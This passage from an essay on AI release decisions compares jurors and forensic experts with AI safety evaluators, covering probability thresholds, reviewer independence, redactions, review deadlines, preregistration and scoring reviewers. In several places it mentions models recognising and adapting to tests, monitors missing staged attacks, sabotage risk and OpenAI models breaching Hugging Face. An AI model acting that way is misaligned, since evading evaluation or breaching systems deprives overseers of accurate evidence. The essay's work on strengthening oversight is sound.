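|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Lay people | Specialists | A number |
| Question | What happened once | How a model will behave | A number |
| Comparable cases | Only the one before them | Many related models | A number |
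| Further evidence | Can't order tests | Design tests and ask for more | Judgement to choose tests, a number to stop |
| Irrelevant information | A judge filters it out | Nobody does | A number |
| Argument | Two opposing sides | Often only the developer's case | Judgement |
| Explanation | Need not give reasons | Must write them down | Neither |
| Subject | Can't change the traces it left | May adapt to the test | Judgement |

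Jurors are more likely than specialists to accept a calculation because they can't follow it. With specialists, this removes one of Tribe's objections to using numbers, but it doesn't make the inputs to the calculation any better.

The second and more important difference is that a juror's story explains why someone did something on a particular night, whereas an evaluator needs to know how often a model with millions of users will do harmful things. A vivid account of one failure can't show whether it will recur once in a hundred conversations or once in a million. Replaying real conversations can show this, at least for common faults. Related models also give the evaluator some basis for the prior odds, provided the new model isn't too different from them.

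Unlike jurors, evaluators can run more tests. This is mostly an advantage, but it can tempt evaluators who expect a model to be safe to blame each failure on the test, adjust it and try again. If an unsafe model passes a test 20% of the time, it will pass at least once in three independent attempts 49% of the time. If safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of that eventual pass is 0.49 instead of 0.2. The evaluators may have had a good reason for each adjustment, so they have to limit the number of attempts in advance. Choosing the next test still takes judgement, because someone has to think of an explanation that the earlier tests didn't rule out.

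A trial judge keeps certain information from the jury, but evaluators may know the launch date, what the model cost to train and what a rival is about to release. Simon's work suggests that such knowledge could change how evaluators interpret a technical result, even if they never mention it. A formula with a fixed list of inputs prevents the launch date from influencing the result only if the people who supply the inputs don't know the date either. A company could have some of its graders score transcripts without telling them which model produced the transcripts or what depends on the score.

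Jurors also hear from someone whose job is to attack the other side's case. A developer's safety case may have no such opponent, and a formula for combining evidence won't add a danger that nobody listed. This is a reason to let a critic raise any doubt, even without giving a probability. Evaluators can then estimate a rough probability for it.

Evaluators can give reasons under either approach. French criminal law, as Engel (2008) explains in *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction*, requires judges to say only whether they are convinced, not how they became convinced. If an evaluator reported only a personal conviction, a board would have no way to check it. But written reasons may only record a view that has already changed how the evaluator reads the evidence. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people gave too much weight to whatever they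 read first unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgement. Telling them after they had read the evidence didn't help.

People also leave things out when they explain themselves. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a story, and only one fully considered every element that the judge's instructions required. A safety team can reduce these omissions with a template that makes reviewers respond to each item.

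The last difference is the best argument for overall judgement. A defendant may lie, but a fingerprint doesn't change when the defendant learns how examiners work. In a safety test, the evidence is the model's behaviour, and a more capable model may recognise a test that its predecessor didn't. Detection rates measured on older models would then be out of date, perhaps without any sign of this in the new results. An evaluator can still use the old rates in a calculation, but first has to judge whether they apply to the new model.

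On balance, these differences make numerical estimates more useful for release decisions than for trials, mainly because evaluators estimate rates and can test many models. Evaluators need judgement most when deciding which dangers and explanations to include.

### Whether expertise removes the biases

Evaluators might reasonably object that most of these experiments used students. Forensic experts provide a test of that objection because they spend years learning to interpret one kind of evidence.

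In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each. They told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this information. In fact, each examiner had judged their pair a match in their own work about five years earlier. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one said that there wasn't enough information to tell, and one stood by the original decision.

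Five people are too few to show how often this happens, and the misleading story was unusually strong. In a follow-up with six examiners and milder cues, most decisions stayed the same. Some changed even without any misleading information, so experts can be inconsistent as well as biased.

DNA evidence can be open to interpretation too, particularly when a sample mixes several people's DNA. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian took a mixture from a real rape case in which the original analysts had said they couldn't exclude a suspect. They showed it to 17 other analysts without the case details. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the result inconclusive and one agreed with the original finding. No comparison group saw the details, so ordinary disagreement among analysts may explain part of the difference from the original finding.

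Fingerprint examiners now learn to note the main features of a crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's, according to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2022). Otherwise they may find what they hope to find. AI evaluators could similarly write down what would count as deception or sabotage before they read a model's transcripts. The evidence for this comes from fingerprints and DNA. Applying it to AI evaluation seems fair, because a transcript often leaves at least as much room for interpretation as a smudged print, but we can't tell from forensic work how large the effect is among evaluators.

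Judges are a closer comparison in one respect, since they weigh a whole case. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington watched four trial judges work through two cases from their studies of mock jurors. Like the jurors, the judges built stories, but they searched earlier for the facts that would decide the verdict and paid more attention to witnesses' credibility. They then often matched the case to one they remembered, such as a typical barroom brawl. This was only a pilot study, but an experienced evaluator might take the same shortcut and treat a new model as another version of the last one, which would be most dangerous if the new model had learned to recognise tests.

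Experience doesn't give experts a shared understanding of verbal standards either. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports that judges' figures for "beyond a reasonable doubt" closely match those from surveys around 1970. But judges varied widely on several other standards, including "probable cause". They also gave nearly the same figures for "probable cause" as for "preponderance of the evidence", although the law defines the two differently. Safety teams probably won't agree on what "sufficiently minimize" means without a number, since judges disagree about terms they use at work.

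### Learning without answers

Experts do become reliable in some fields. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions that make it reliable. The situation must contain regular patterns, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, while people who make long-term political forecasts generally can't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

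Courts don't meet the second condition. *Jury Decision Making* points out that in most cases nobody can know whether a jury reached the right verdict, because new evidence such as a DNA test or a confession rarely turns up later. Evaluators get somewhat more feedback on models they release, because monitoring soon reveals common faults, but they rarely get such feedback on models they hold back.

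Suppose reviewers believe that a model with a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of being unsafe, when the true figure is 5%. If they could see how ten such models turned out, they would probably find at most one unsafe. If the chance were really 50%, they would see so few only about 1% of the time, so they would soon discover their mistake. But if they hold all ten back, they learn nothing about the sign's accuracy, and may come to regard it as well established because they have relied on it so often.

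A developer can get some of the missing answers in ways that a court can't. It still has the withheld model, so it can keep testing it, in a sealed environment if necessary, to see whether the feared behaviour appears in realistic work. It can also give reviewers a mix of ordinary models and models with planted flaws, then tell them which were which. This would let reviewers practise on cases with known answers and discover their false alarms, which go unseen in real release decisions. As with other positive controls, though, a good score would be weaker evidence of how well reviewers judge models that became dangerous by accident.

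## Institutional limits: independence, access and time

Jurors usually know less about the evidence than AI evaluators do, but they are better protected from pressure. A court draws their names at random, and lawyers for both sides can object to some of them. Jurors get the same small fee whatever they decide, and will probably never deal with either side again. English courts have been unable to punish jurors for their verdicts since 1670. The judge, rather than the prosecutor or the defendant, decides what evidence they hear.

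A developer's own safety team is not independent. Its members depend on the company for their salaries, may own shares in it, and may have to delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months. Outside reviewers are more independent, but the developer usually chooses them and decides what they can see and when. These pressures can distort a release decision whether or not the company uses a release threshold.

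### Reviewers chosen by the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer that works inside the company with access like an employee's. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

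METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, takes no payment for its work. It relies on donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR therefore depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

In early 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of these companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that it contested few redactions, partly to keep good relations with the companies. Partly for the same reason, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

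METR and Redwood Research faced a similar problem when they investigated how OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face. They worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

Nobody has measured how far such pressures shift AI evaluators' conclusions, but psychologists have measured a similar effect among forensic experts. In real trials, experts' scores tended to favour the side that had hired them, but that could have been because lawyers picked experts who already leaned their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether being hired also changes an expert's opinion. They paid 108 forensic psychologists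 and psychiatrists to score files on the same four offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

The "prosecution" experts tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The largest gap between the groups for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ. The gaps were larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires judgements about traits such as remorse, than on an instrument based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. A scoring rule with countable inputs therefore seems to reduce this bias, though it doesn't remove it.

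Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores. When asked who was most vulnerable to the bias, participants typically named people in a different kind of job from their own, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. A reviewer's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore weak evidence. The effect may be larger among AI safety reviewers, because they have longer relationships with developers than the experts had with their supposed employers. It may also be smaller, because they aren't helping one side to win a case and many chose the work because they worry about AI.

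The choice of reviewer can matter even if being hired biases nobody. Suppose five equally competent reviewers would put a model's chance of being unsafe at 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.8% and 3%. If the release threshold is 1%, the model fails on the middle estimate. A developer that knew how each reviewer tends to judge could hire the first, receive an honest estimate of 0.5%, and release the model.

A trial in Gujarat, India, shows that changing how reviewers are chosen, paid and checked can make them more truthful. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative over two years with 473 factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the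 measurements. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and factories responded by polluting less. The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Reviewers of AI systems have to interpret evidence that is much less clear than a particle reading, which makes a false report harder to catch.

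The Gujarat auditors reported dishonestly even though they had a fixed limit to apply. An AI evaluator with a release threshold has subtler ways to reach a convenient answer. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 10%, and an informative red-teaming campaign fails to break the model. With the likelihood ratio of about 0.11 from the earlier example, the probability falls to 1.2%, which is still too high. If someone argues for a prior of 8% instead, it falls to 0.96% and the company can release the model. A critic can at least question the 8%. Under holistic judgement, the evaluator can reach the same decision without arguing about the prior, just by coming to find the campaign a little more convincing.

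Anthropic also gave a model, Mythos 5, internal documents and asked it whether the August risk report was honest, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Mythos 5 called the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model is a cheap reviewer, but Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, and part of the report was about whether Mythos 5 could be trusted. Its criticisms are more useful than its praise because people with access to the internal documents can check them.

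### What reviewers can see and publish

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have varied between reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts with and without redactions. In spring 2026, METR saw five passages that the public version of the February risk report left out. It also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

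The table compares METR's two reviews of the August report with the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic announced those terms on 15 October, before either review appeared, but both reviews had begun under earlier agreements.

| | October review | November review | Terms announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
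| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices, but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| What METR could tell readers about redactions | Reported that there were none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Can publicly dispute them without revealing what they hide |

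Anthropic didn't use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues made only small changes after its comments, such as clearer wording, and kept their conclusions. But a right of veto makes all published reviews harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer would find 30 of 100 reports inadequate, and developers block half of the critical reviews. Readers would see 85 reviews, of which 15, or 18%, were critical. They would think developers' reports were better than they are, even though every review they read was honest.

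METR had far more access in November, but Anthropic also redacted far more of what METR wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore learned what METR concluded but couldn't check most of its reasoning.

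METR's access showed how much a summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace, which was the early-warning threshold. Anthropic was less certain in the private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

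Estimates of 1.97 and 1.5 would both count as "not yet two". But if the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 46% for the first estimate and 5% for the second. A fixed threshold makes a misleading summary easier to detect, but only if outsiders can see the estimate and its uncertainty as well as the verdict. A verdict of "low risk" may not be based on a figure that outsiders could ask to see.

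Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the post quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company with a purely commercial motive would make the same redactions, and readers can't tell which motive was behind a given one. A second reviewer with full access could check whether each redaction was necessary without making anything public.

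The Gujarat researchers could expose false audits because they took their own measurements. An evaluator who sees only a developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning, as METR did in October, but can't discover that a log is missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, so the original schedule would have left them with the less complete set.

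The terms announced in October address several of these problems. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps the six apart from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, where reviewers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic does not share model architecture, because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to when the need is great enough.

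Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, mainly because banks have to let examiners in, while Anthropic offered METR this access voluntarily. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed that month, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't set out how it should work. According to the Indian Express report, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

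Research on banks also suggests a way to detect lenient examiners. State and federal examiners take turns reviewing some American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. If developers had to alternate between evaluators, outsiders could make the same comparison, but they would need many reviews, and the models would change between them.

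### Decisions made against a deadline

US drug regulators have worked to deadlines since 1992, when companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. In their original figures, the odds that a company would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The size of the effect was very uncertain even in those figures, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

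FDA officials found errors in the data, so the 5.5 figure is unreliable. The authors published a correction but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Drugs that are hard to assess could still explain some of the link, since they may both take longer to review and turn out to be riskier.

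The FDA limits how often a useless drug may pass its trial, but that limit could not have prevented this because it applies only to whether a drug works. Reviewers judge side effects more broadly. An AI developer would have the same gap if it set a release threshold for biological weapons but had only a general impression of the other dangers. A rushed decision would be most likely to go wrong on those other dangers.

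The US government has reportedly asked developers to let it see their most powerful models 30 days before release. That is enough time to run many automated tests, but it is short for a review of a company's whole argument. METR spent 11 weeks on its November assessment. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so finishing such a review in 30 days would require at least four people working full-time, if they could divide the work.

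Extra time can settle a dispute about the inputs. In the example above, one failed red-teaming campaign left a 1.2% chance that the model was unsafe, just above the threshold. A second, independent campaign that also failed would lower this to about 0.14%, so the evaluators would no longer need to argue over whether the prior was 8% or 10%. But if each campaign takes the same team three weeks, the team can finish only one in 30 days.

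With a threshold of 1%, an estimate of 1.2% means the work is unfinished. Someone who judges the evidence as a whole might feel that one strong campaign with no bad results is enough, especially on day 29. But a threshold also has a weakness, because evaluators could meet it by lowering the prior, which takes an afternoon, instead of running the second campaign, which takes three weeks.

The consequence of missing a review deadline matters as much as the length of the review. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug doesn't go on sale automatically. If a developer could release its model on day 31 whatever the government had found, officials would bear the burden of proof and the developer would gain from handing over evidence slowly. The review period should therefore start when reviewers have everything they asked for. The Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework,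 Semafor reports, so outsiders can't easily see how officials handle such questions.

A review just before release comes late for a model that the developer's staff already use. METR avoided this in its study of four companies by examining each company's most capable internal models, whether or not the company planned to release them. METR wants such reviews at regular intervals.

### Fixing the criteria before testing

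The simplest remedy is for evaluators to write down their criteria before the first test. Those who use a threshold should record the definition of "unsafe", the prior, the list of tests, the number of attempts allowed and the threshold. Those who prefer holistic judgement can list the findings that would make them withhold the model and name earlier models for comparison. Evaluators should give a copy of the document to someone outside the company so that any later change is visible.

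Medicine provides some evidence that it helps to commit to a measure before seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials that a US government institute had funded to test treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care was also improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. But it did stop researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing which one had come out best.

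A developer could still cheat by testing the model privately and then registering criteria it knows the model will meet. Embedded evaluators could check the logs for earlier tests, which someone who sees only the final report could not do. A stricter rule would require registration before training ends, but the developer may not yet know which dangers matter most, so evaluators need to be able to add tests when something unexpected happens. Dropping a test or loosening a threshold should require the agreement of someone outside the company, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their thresholds just as their models reached them.

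### Separating the threshold from the estimate

People who know they need a probability estimate below 1% may unintentionally keep working until they get one. Having one body estimate the probability and another set the threshold could reduce this risk. The second body could seal its threshold and reveal it only once the estimate was final.

Outsiders could also look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If a company's last 20 estimates included seven between 0.8% and 1% and none between 1% and 1.2%, something would probably be wrong. A developer with three or four major releases a year would take a long time to produce enough estimates for this check.

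Sealing the threshold works less well over time, since people can guess it after a few decisions. It also doesn't stop estimators who want the model released from giving a very low figure. Separation is harder still under holistic judgement, because "safe enough" combines an estimate of the danger with a view on how much danger to accept. A company could ask its evaluators to describe only the danger and leave the board to decide whether to accept it, but the evaluators would then need some way to express how large the danger was, which in practice pushes them back towards numbers.

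Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take on some of this work. It could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it. Reviewers chosen and commissioned by the trust would depend less on the managers whose decisions they were judging.

### A written case against release

Every safety case argues for release, so a company could require someone to write the opposing case. That person should have the same access as the people who wrote the safety case and no stake in the launch date. The board would read both documents together, and the developer would have to answer each serious objection in writing. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that the objections should form one connected story.

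The exercise can become a formality. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate. A company would therefore do better to give the job to someone who really doubts that the model is safe, if it has such a person.

Asking for the most likely route to harm, with a rough probability, would help the board separate serious objections from imaginative ones. This would address a criticism some could raise, that a capable author can make any model sound dangerous. The probability would be open to dispute, as are those in the safety case. For a minor update, a page might be enough.

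### Publishing disagreement

When a panel announces only its joint verdict, outsiders can't tell a unanimous decision from a narrow one. This matters most under holistic judgement, where a dissenting opinion may be the only sign of pressure. If members give numerical estimates, the panel can publish them all. Suppose five members put the chance that a model is unsafe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8%, 3% and 6%. Under a 1% threshold, the middle estimate of 0.8% would allow release, but the average of about 2% would not. If the members are equally credible, the panel should use the average, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried member is correct. The panel should choose the method in advance, or a chair who favours release could pick the middle estimate afterwards.

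Published criticism can also lead to better reports. When METR found the evidence in part of Anthropic's February report inadequate, it published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed. It expected Anthropic to revise the report to match. METR (2026) similarly reviewed the February and March versions of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6.

Evaluators who dissent can face retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have protection from retaliation, broad access, and control over their findings. A panel could publish its estimates without names, but in a team of five, colleagues would probably guess who gave each one.

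The larger objection is secrecy, since a dissent is hard to assess without the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers could then tell which evaluators are competent, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, whose own work would face the same scrutiny. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. McCandlish's objection applies most strongly to details that would help rivals build more capable models. It is much weaker for evidence about monitoring failures or bad conduct in tests, although some of that could help attackers.

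### Scoring past judgements

Evaluators can record forecasts that someone can check later. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two reviewers estimate the chance that a company's monitors will miss a staged attack, and one says 10% and the other 60%. If the monitors miss it, the first reviewer scores 0.81 and the second 0.16. If they catch it, the scores are 0.01 and 0.36. Reviewers get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

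The reviewers shouldn't choose their own questions, because they could pick easy ones, and the developer shouldn't choose them either. Scores would still be of little use for judging estimates of very rare disasters, but they would show whether a reviewer tends to be too optimistic about safeguards and monitoring, which is roughly the bias to expect from someone who wants to be invited back.

Scoring reviewers would help only if the scores affected who got the work. A developer still free to choose might prefer a friendly reviewer with a poor record. Under a system like Gujarat's, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign reviewers at random from those with good records. This would remove the developer's choice of reviewer and most of the reviewer's reason to please the developer.

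Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but very few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. Choosing at random among three reviewers, one of which works closely with a rival, wouldn't achieve much. Training more reviewers will take years and, judging by the sums from Anthropic and Accenture, a great deal of money. In the meantime, the independent body could reserve the full process for models with a high loss ratio and a few randomly chosen minor updates. Including those updates would keep developers from avoiding scrutiny by calling a major release minor.
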